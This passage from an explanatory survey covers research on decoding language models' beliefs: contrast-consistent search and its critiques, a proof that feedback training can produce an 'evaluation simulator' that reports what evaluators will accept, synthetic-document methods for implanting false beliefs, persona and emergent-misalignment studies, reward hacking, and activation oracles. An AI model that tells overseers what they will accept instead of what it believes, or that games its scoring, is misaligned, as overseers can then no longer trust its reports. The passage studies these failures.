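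4. They train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the prompt is true.

The normalization is necessary because the two prompts differ most obviously in their final word. Suppose one number in the activations is 5 for prompts ending in "Yes" and −5 for those ending in "No", plus 1 if the prompt is true and minus 1 if it is false. The table adds a question about whether cats are reptiles.

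| Prompt | Truth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | 6 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | false | −6 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | false | 4 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? No | true | −4 | 1 |

The number averages 5 for prompts ending in "Yes" and −5 for prompts ending in "No", so it mostly shows how the prompt ends. Once the researchers subtract each group's average, it shows only whether the prompt is true.

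Training adjusts the probe to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Writing *p*(yes) and *p*(no) for the probe's outputs on the two prompts, the loss for one question is

(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes the probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

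| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | First term | Other term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS answers a question by averaging *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). The average is 0.85 in the top row, so the answer is "yes", and 0.15 in the bottom row, so the answer is "no". Both rows have the same loss, so the loss can't be used to tell whether a probe marks truth or falsehood.

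Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring both interpretations of each probe against the correct answers and reporting the better score. This uses labels, but only to choose between the two interpretations in each test. They also point out that conjunctions could identify the correct interpretation without labels. Joining a true claim to a false one with "and" always produces a false claim, so the group containing the joined claims must be the false one.

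### How well it worked

The researchers tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included most of the test material. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any general bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 percent of the time. Linear probes trained with labels reached 83.7 percent.

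The gain from CCS over the models' own answers varied between models. It was almost 13 points for T5, which accounts for more than half of the average improvement, while for RoBERTa, CCS did about 2 points worse than the model's own answers. Several of the tests also involved little knowledge of the world, such as those asking whether a film review was positive or what topic a text was about. Success on these is weak evidence about what the model believes about the world.

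Transfer between tasks provides better evidence. A probe fitted without labels, using only Amazon product reviews, averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets. A direction that tracked something peculiar to product reviews should not have worked so well on the other tasks.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with questions and incorrect answers. This barely affected most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the model seemed to still represent the right answers while giving wrong ones. Starting with correct answers affected the model in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate mistakes. CCS also held up only on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the prompt. On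 activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

The researchers acknowledge that CCS can work only if the model evaluates whether text is true while processing it. They did not test it on models that were lying. They also found that a much simpler method did nearly as well. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between the two normalized activations in each pair vary most. This method was right 70.1 percent of the time without using the consistency requirement, so building the pairs may have mattered more than the loss.

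### The loss fits any set of answers

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that the loss has no special connection with knowledge. A probe can follow any division of questions into two groups, such as those with an even number of letters and those with an odd number. It outputs 1 for the "Yes" prompt and 0 for the "No" prompt on questions in one group, and the reverse on questions in the other. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, even though the probe's answer in this example depends only on whether the number of letters is even.

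The top and bottom rows of the loss table show why this works for less confident probes too. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, and a probe can swap them for some questions and not for others. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this for a slightly corrected form of the loss. For any probe and any list of yes-or-no answers, right or wrong, there is another probe with the same loss that gives exactly those answers.

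The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a probe. CCS uses linear probes, which can count letters only if the model's activations already contain the result in a suitable form. So the researchers tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

The researchers began with film reviews. They wrote a pair of prompts for each review, one ending by calling it positive and the other negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to both prompts in the pair. The unsupervised methods had identified sentiment well on ordinary prompts. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment was 50 percent, the same as guessing, and they sorted the reviews by the added word instead. PCA did this reliably, while CCS did it in many runs but not all, depending on the random numbers used to start training.

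The probe can't lower the loss by detecting the added word alone, because both prompts in a pair contain the same word. It has to detect a combination of word and label, for example by giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". This combination is meaningless, but a linear probe could read it, and it seems to have given CCS a wrong solution with a low loss.

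In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied and included her opinion on whether the review was positive. The methods predicted Alice's opinion, which the researchers had assigned at random, instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may just be detecting whether the label at the end of the prompt repeats the word used for Alice's view, rather than representing anyone's opinion.

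That explanation doesn't work for their next experiment, in which the prompt never stated Alice's view of the text. Alice's task was to name the topics of short texts. In the examples, she answered correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they remained accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answer, although the activations also visibly clustered by Alice's expected answer.

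This is close to the difference between a translator and a human simulator. The activations seem to contain both the right answer and what a particular character would say, and both satisfy the consistency requirement. Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers could still be read from the activations, but CCS had no reliable way to choose them over the character's answers without labels.

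The researchers also varied the wording of questions from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate. They take this as a sign that the methods are not detecting knowledge, because an irrelevant instruction should make no difference. But the instruction may be relevant, since it could change whether the model evaluates a claim as a statement about the world or as something people often say. Either way, someone without labels can't tell which wording gives the best results.

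### Replies and later variants

Burns had argued in defense in 2022, before these experiments, that a model might represent several things that behave like truth, but if there were only a few, researchers could list them and work out which was the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there are probably many. Predicting internet text requires information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

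Even a short list of candidates would leave the hardest part of the problem unsolved, because consistency couldn't distinguish a representation of what is true from a representation of what most experts think.

A defender could also say that the consistency loss was never essential. The paired prompts are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so a search for the strongest difference between them should often find truth. The success of PCA fits this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agree more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracy would, and they accept that paired prompts may remain useful for interpretability. But the method then depends on truth being the most prominent difference left after normalization, which a researcher without labels can't check.

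According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fry and colleagues changed the CCS loss in 2023 and got better accuracy, but the probe's outputs then mostly fell near 0.5, which makes them hard to interpret as probabilities. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalization instead. In CCS, normalization removes the strongest difference between the prompts, which is the final "Yes" or "No", but the next strongest difference may not be knowledge either. Cluster-norm therefore sorts the examples into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately.

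This should help with "Banana" and "Shed". If the two words form separate clusters, every "positive" prompt in the "Banana" cluster has the same combination of word and label, so subtracting the cluster's average removes that combination. It is less clear how this could help with a character's beliefs, because removing distractions makes the remaining candidates easier to find but doesn't determine which is the model's own belief.

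### What feedback can't guarantee

Developers might try to avoid decoding activations by rewarding a system for correct answers until it becomes honest. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training of this kind is certain to succeed, even if all the feedback is correct.

In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, so they can check the system's answers about temperature. The reports don't record whether the sun was shining, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make an informed guess. The developers can't observe the sun either, so they can't reward the system for being right about it. At most, they can reward answers that match their own guess.

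Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value most probable under the system's own model of the world. The two can differ. Suppose a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99 percent of the time. If the assistants wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats this, the referee's decision is honest but not truthful.

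The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones, so training on correct answers looks promising, at least for questions that developers can check.

But if the evaluators make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, the reward favors dishonesty. Suppose the developers assume that every warm day is sunny. The system may be able to tell from the rainfall that one warm day was overcast, but it gets the reward only if it answers "sunny". The paper proves that every system that performs optimally under such feedback is an "evaluation simulator", which, like the human simulator in the SmartVault, gives the answer the evaluator would accept. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system can't predict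 them and may do best by reporting its own best guess.

The main theorem covers the more favorable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would accept.

1. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers achieve both goals.
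2. Consider a system that pursues the evaluator's approval perfectly in all situations. During training it earns as much reward as an honest system could.
3. If the training procedure may produce any system that performs optimally in training, it may therefore produce this one.
4. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, this system gives the evaluator's answer even though its own model of the world favors a different one.

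In the weather reporter example, suppose the wind gauge jams after training and the reports always show no wind. An honest system that learned about the fault would estimate the wind from the other measurements. An evaluation simulator would say "no wind" if it expected the developers to trust the gauge. Both systems would have given the same answers during training because the gauge worked then.

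The theorem assumes that each question asks for the value of one variable, that the system answers with a single best guess, and that it can't be mistaken about what it observes. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes concept mismatch. This makes the result more discouraging, because feedback can fail to guarantee honesty even when the system's concepts don't need to be translated into the developers' concepts.

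The assumption in step 3 matters most. It requires that the training procedure not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training, but real procedures usually favor some over others. They might favor honest systems, perhaps because reporting one's own estimate takes less computation than also working out what an evaluator would think. The theorem does not establish how likely an honest result is. It shows that any guarantee would have to come from something other than the feedback, such as a known bias in the training procedure. Similarly, many probes satisfy the CCS loss, and which one is found depends on the training procedure.

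### Reading internal states

The theorem doesn't cover methods that read internal states. The paper models a system as a rule that determines its behavior in each situation, and feedback depends only on that behavior and on what the developers can observe. An honest system and an evaluation simulator look the same in training because they behave the same. Their activations could still differ, because the honest system might work out the weather and report it, while the simulator also works out what the developers will accept. If developers could recognize this difference, they could treat the two systems differently, and the proof would fail at step 3.

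Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on using interpretability tools to provide feedback, though they do not explicitly say that their result does not apply to such methods. Christiano and colleagues had also concluded that developers would probably need information beyond a reporter's behavior.

However, a similar argument applies to decoders that learn from labels. Suppose developers train a probe for sunshine using days on which they worked out the weather correctly. On these days, "the sun was shining" and "the developers would conclude that the sun was shining" have the same truth value, so a probe could get a perfect score by reading either one. The two statements would differ in truth value only on days when the developers got the weather wrong.

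Even without better labels, researchers might be able to tell a system's representation of sunshine from its representation of the developers' opinion by changing each one. If the system also forecasts the next day's temperature, changing the sunshine representation should change the forecast, but changing the opinion representation should not. This works only if the two representations are separate and researchers can change one without disturbing the other.

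## Implanted facts and beliefs voiced in role-play

To check a method for reading a model's beliefs, researchers usually have to guess what the model believes. They can avoid some of this guesswork by training the model to assert a specific false claim. If a probe then labels that claim true, its success can't be explained by the model usually being right. Researchers still have to find out whether the model believes the claim or has only learned to repeat it.

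### Forty thousand documents about a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, about 100 degrees hotter than usual. They began with several paragraphs describing a world in which this was true. These included supporting evidence and consequences, because a false fact raises questions that a single sentence can't answer. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, would a year still be the same length?

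A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers trained Llama to predict the text of these documents and of 40,000 ordinary web pages. Including the web pages made Llama less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. This method is called synthetic document finetuning.

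The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers used 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in tasks that involved it only indirectly.

The study covered 24 claims, which the researchers sorted by how hard they expected each to be to implant.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
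| Events before that date | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For comparison, the researchers tried to produce the same beliefs in two other ways. One was a system prompt, which contains instructions the model reads before the conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. The other was AlphaEdit, a later weight-editing method related to ROME. It can only link one item to another, so they had to break each description into single-sentence claims.

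### Using the claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, their term for how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They first tested whether the model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

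Prompting and training on documents both did well on these tests, except with egregious claims, while AlphaEdit did badly. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. When asked to improve a trading program, the model trained on documents built the ratios into its code and cited the invented scientist credited with discovering the effect, although the task mentioned neither the ratios nor the scientist.

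The other two methods worked less well than training on documents once the researchers challenged the models. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, but the model trained on documents still said that it had passed with 52 percent of the vote. Most claims implanted with documents also survived a four-turn debate in which Claude pointed out contradictions.

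The researchers tried different ways of making another model, Qwen3-32B, reason longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently weakened the implanted claims. In one example, the model considered 350°F, noted that this was common advice, and still chose the implanted 450°F. It is unclear whether this means the belief is strong, because the researchers note that training may never have taught models to use reasoning to question what they take to be true.

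Egregious claims held up less well. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. More generally, the probability that the original model assigned to a false answer was a good predictor of how well the documents would implant it, and more probable answers were easier to implant.

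### Inside the model

The third test was whether the model represented the implanted claims like true statements. Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on unrelated facts and applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the truth. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Both prompting and the documents usually produced this reversal, again except for the most egregious claims.

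In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on all but one of these topics and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents.

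This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on earlier events are more telling, because the documents had to override something the model had learned. For the later events, the model had learned nothing that contradicted the claims and already treated many of them as plausible.

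A difference that a probe detects may not be disbelief. The researchers examined one such probe and found that it relied partly on whether a claim resembled a hypothetical scenario and partly on how ordinary the claim seemed. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, so the probe may have learned to detect surprise.

### Learning a falsehood and learning to pretend

The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice made training less effective at implanting the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the original model could easily recognize such documents as untrustworthy, so during training it either didn't use this ability or took up the claims in spite of it.

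Training the model to pretend had a very different effect. The researchers used sample conversations with an instruction that the facts were false but the model must act as if they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, a model could voice someone's false beliefs fluently without coming to share them.

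### Fifteen people from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with fifteen personas. Ten were real people, including Thucydides, Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

For each persona, they collected 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but would probably have been accepted by the person. Darwin's included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They also collected 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so a probe that tracks only what is true should treat them alike. If the model takes on Darwin's beliefs, the statement about the aether should move towards the true side and the era-false ones should not.

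The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- A system prompt described the persona's identity, period, style and knowledge.
- The conversation began with up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life, without giving a name.
- Further training used 300 answers written in character.
- A longer procedure called Open Character Training had the model learn from a written account of the persona's outlook and from self-descriptions in character.
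- For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model's behavior harmful on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

The last method did not involve the fifteen personas, so the researchers tested it on different statements. These included "historical-evil" falsehoods, which denied well-documented atrocities or praised the people responsible for them.

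The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that known false statements averaged 0 and known true ones averaged 1. They also tested behavior by writing a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for the three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B.

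| Training | Shift towards true | Defended when challenged | Later answer fits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figure of +0.12 measures how much era-believed statements gained on era-false ones, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two.

After training on answers in character, the model identified itself as the persona 98 percent of the time, but the training had little effect on its era-believed falsehoods. It defended 65 percent of statements that were both true and accepted in the persona's time, but only 14 percent of the era-believed falsehoods and 0.5 percent of the era-false ones. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so it could keep speaking as Darwin after withdrawing a claim about the aether.

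All four ways of inducing a persona raised the probe's scores for era-believed statements relative to era-false ones, mostly because the scores of era-believed statements fell less. But part of this effect did not depend much on the particular persona. The gap was 0.88 on the probe's original scale with 32 questions and answers about the right person's life, 0.67 with facts from other personas' lives, and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts about unrelated subjects.

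### What the misaligned model defended

The 56 percent in the table means that the model defended 218 of 390 false claims. These claims fall into 13 categories, only two of which concern historical evil. The model also often defended harmless falsehoods of the same kind as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", although the probe's scores for ordinary factual errors had hardly changed.

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the challenge partly measures a general unwillingness to back down. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model defended only 35 percent of the true statements it had asserted. Across the categories, how often the model defended its statements did not significantly correlate with the shift in the probe's scores. The same training produced both the larger internal shift and the stubborn behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

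The connection between a statement's score and whether the model defended it was clearer for the models trained on answers in character, but still weak, with a correlation of 0.21. These models defended about 7 percent of the era-believed statements that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27 percent of those that scored one standard deviation above.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and misalignment. The researchers trained one model on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace and another on the same number of medical answers. The shift was +0.17 for the Lovelace model, which defended 3 percent of its claims, and +0.44 for the medical model, which defended 46 percent.

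### A ruler that moves

Training on bad medical advice also changed the direction that a truth probe learns. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on the misaligned model, its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original probe's, an angle of about 55 degrees. For the models trained on in-character answers, a similar comparison at an earlier layer gave about 0.97.

Suppose the old direction *u* and the new direction *v* each have length 1 and *u* · *v* = 0.58. Moving a statement's activation by 1 along *v* changes the old probe's score by only 0.58. Moving it by 1 along *u* changes the old probe's score by 1 and the new probe's by 0.58. A fixed probe can therefore understate or overstate a change in what the model now represents as true. Further training can also shift all the scores together, so that 0 and 1 no longer correspond to typical false and true statements.

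The researchers therefore used a new probe and a new scale for each model they had trained, then checked the results with the original probe. For denials of historical atrocities, the shift was +0.29 with the new probe and +0.48 with the original, so retraining the probe had not created the effect.

With Open Character Training, the original probe erred the opposite way. It showed era-believed statements gaining only 0.04 relative to era-false ones, compared with 0.20 for the new probe. Keeping the original direction but resetting the scale raised the figure to 0.39. The low reading therefore came mainly from the outdated scale, even though the direction had turned further than in the misaligned model. Retraining also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model still gets the labelled statements right.

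A reading can also change while the model's weights stay fixed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role-play in which a model talks about the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. As the conversation went on, the factuality readings changed for questions about the topic of the role-play but stayed roughly the same for general facts. A test that uses a persona prompt followed by isolated statements, as in the study of historical figures, may therefore miss changes that build up over a long exchange.

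### Belief or acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that probes could show that a model believes anything, because it might only accept claims. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "accept" to mean treating a claim as settled for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A defense lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the case, but refuse to lend the client money.

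A claim that a system accepts without believing could still do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. It affects what the system does, it has to fit with other claims to some degree, and a system can accept claims about any subject. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes and the evidence and see whether the system still treats the claim as true. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this.

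They also consider the possibility that beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. In that case, too, a researcher would have to observe the system in many settings.

They propose studying behavior first and draw a parallel with neuroscience. Biologists had studied how certain electric fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, the biologists learned that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried narrow signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the fish they would otherwise have missed.

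Friedman and Duede regard the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training, instructions, prompts, tools, and the earlier conversation. In a 2025 study they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which utensils to use. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This finding is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

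They also want tests to be severe, meaning that a system without the trait would almost certainly fail. They don't reject work on internal mechanisms, but they expect it won't be the largest part of the answer.

### The objection against the experiments

The prompted models in *Believe It or Not* illustrate Friedman and Duede's worry. The ordinary truth probe classified the false claims as true whether they came from a prompt or from documents. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that both kinds of model held the same belief, but the prompted models stopped asserting the claims under pressure.

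However, Slocum and colleagues also ran a test that addresses the objection. They told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true, then put both it and the model trained on documents in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the claim was a subtle error or a false event from before the end of the training data, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained model. For these claims, training on documents produced something more like belief than acceptance.

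This test measured behavior, so it supports the method Friedman and Duede recommend, while weakening their suggestion that models may only accept things. But probes can also be used in different contexts. When Slocum and colleagues applied their truth probe while telling the models to scrutinize what they had learned, its readings fell more for the prompted models than for those trained on documents. The probe had failed to distinguish them earlier partly because it was used in only one setting.

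Responsiveness to evidence is harder to judge. A model that learns a claim from documents labelled as false is not responding to evidence about the claim's source. Yet models trained on documents often gave up a claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A search result supporting the falsehood swayed the original model about as easily. If believing something requires keeping it despite a contrary search result, much of what the model learned in its original training would not count as belief either. The model might have no beliefs, or it might have beliefs and trust search results too much.

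The inverse cube law is another difficult case. The model might accept the law for the sake of solving problems, or it might have two conflicting beliefs that different questions bring out. Raising the stakes without changing the question would help distinguish these possibilities.

Behavior can also mislead. The probe measured a larger internal shift in the misaligned model, which was trained on bad medical advice, than after Open Character Training, even though Open Character Training led models to defend their claims at least as often. The misaligned model's shift was mainly in particular subjects, yet it defended falsehoods of every kind. Friedman and Duede could reply that better behavioral tests would have revealed the difference. They may be right, since Sturgeon and colleagues did not vary the stakes, but we learned from the probe that such tests were needed.

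Some failures appear only in settings that neither study tried. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then spoke favorably of it. Next, the researchers trained them on tasks where they could cheat in this way. If the models had believed that cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat should not have made them more broadly misaligned, but it did. Telling a model during this later training that cheating was acceptable prevented the broader misalignment. In other experiments, documents predictably influenced later learning when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad behavior.

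## Language models trained to describe activations

Most of the decoders described so far could find only what researchers had named in advance, and sparse autoencoders list concepts rather than whole claims. A newer approach is to train a second language model to take activations as input and write about them in English. Researchers can ask this model about anything, or let it write without asking a specific question.

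### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models (oracles) to answer questions about the activations of a target model. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target.

The researchers run the target on some text and save its activations from one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each of the first two question marks is a placeholder for one saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, they combine the saved vector *v* with the oracle's own vector *h* at that placeholder:

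*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|.

This adds to *h* a vector with the direction of *v* and the length of *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes its answer.

The oracle learns how the target's activations encode information by training on about a million examples with known answers. The examples are of three kinds.

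| Source of the activations | Typical question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A chat in which the target follows special instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional |
| A text that researchers have already classified | Is this sentiment positive? | Yes or no |
| Up to 20 neighboring tokens of ordinary text | Which tokens came just before (or after) these? | The tokens themselves |

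All the answers come from the text or its existing labels, so the researchers don't need to know what any activation represents. Some of the yes-or-no questions ask whether a statement is true, so the oracle also learns to judge truth from activations, as a truth probe does.

### Facts that appear nowhere in the prompt

An oracle trained this way might learn only to recover the words the target has just read, a problem called text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on information that was in a target's weights but not in its prompt. They used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original model's activations named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

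In another test, the researchers invented 100 people, gave each six attributes, including a favorite food and a country of origin, and trained targets on biographies of them. A target then read only "My name is Maria Silva", and they asked the oracle for Maria's favorite food. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 percent of such questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent.

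These scores are low, but it isn't clear how much of this information the activations contained. The targets answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80 percent of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their knowledge was fragile. A target may also retrieve a person's favorite food only when answering a question about it, and this prompt contained no question.

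An oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) repeated the secret-word test with four oracles. One was right 6 percent of the time with activations from halfway through the target's layers and 41 percent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through. An oracle's failure to mention a fact is therefore weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

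### Poor confidence and learned blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal for any of the four oracles. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle reported 100 percent confidence in both a correct answer and an incorrect one.

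It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appeared. In the same example, this method assigned 75 percent to the correct answer and 10 percent to the incorrect one. Having the oracle score each of the 20 possible secret words worked best, and more than doubled the accuracy of one oracle. But this requires a list of possible answers, and one of the main reasons for using an oracle was to avoid needing such a list.

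Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse after training on the particular model they would examine. They made copies of Qwen3-8B with secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", and trained oracles on the copies' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word, and 35 percent for those trained on a copy with the same word.

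When the oracle failed to name the secret word, probes could still find it in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle even though it was missing from the answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present in every training example but never helped to answer a question. If so, an oracle could also learn to ignore a target's most stable beliefs, since these may leave a similar trace whatever the target is reading.

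### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need such questions. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models that start as copies of the target model.

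1. The verbalizer receives one activation, *h*, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector, *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring *ĥ* close to *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild *h* more accurately.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²),

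where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The score does not measure whether the descriptions are readable English, and in some early experiments they turned into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of ordinary texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries. Training on the summaries alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

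The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a user mentioned vodka in an English message and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions included references to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

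### Editing a description to change a choice

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can intervene on a model by editing the description of an activation. Opus 4.6 followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

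That edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

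This resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, because changing what the model represented as true changed what it chose to do. But the behavior varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

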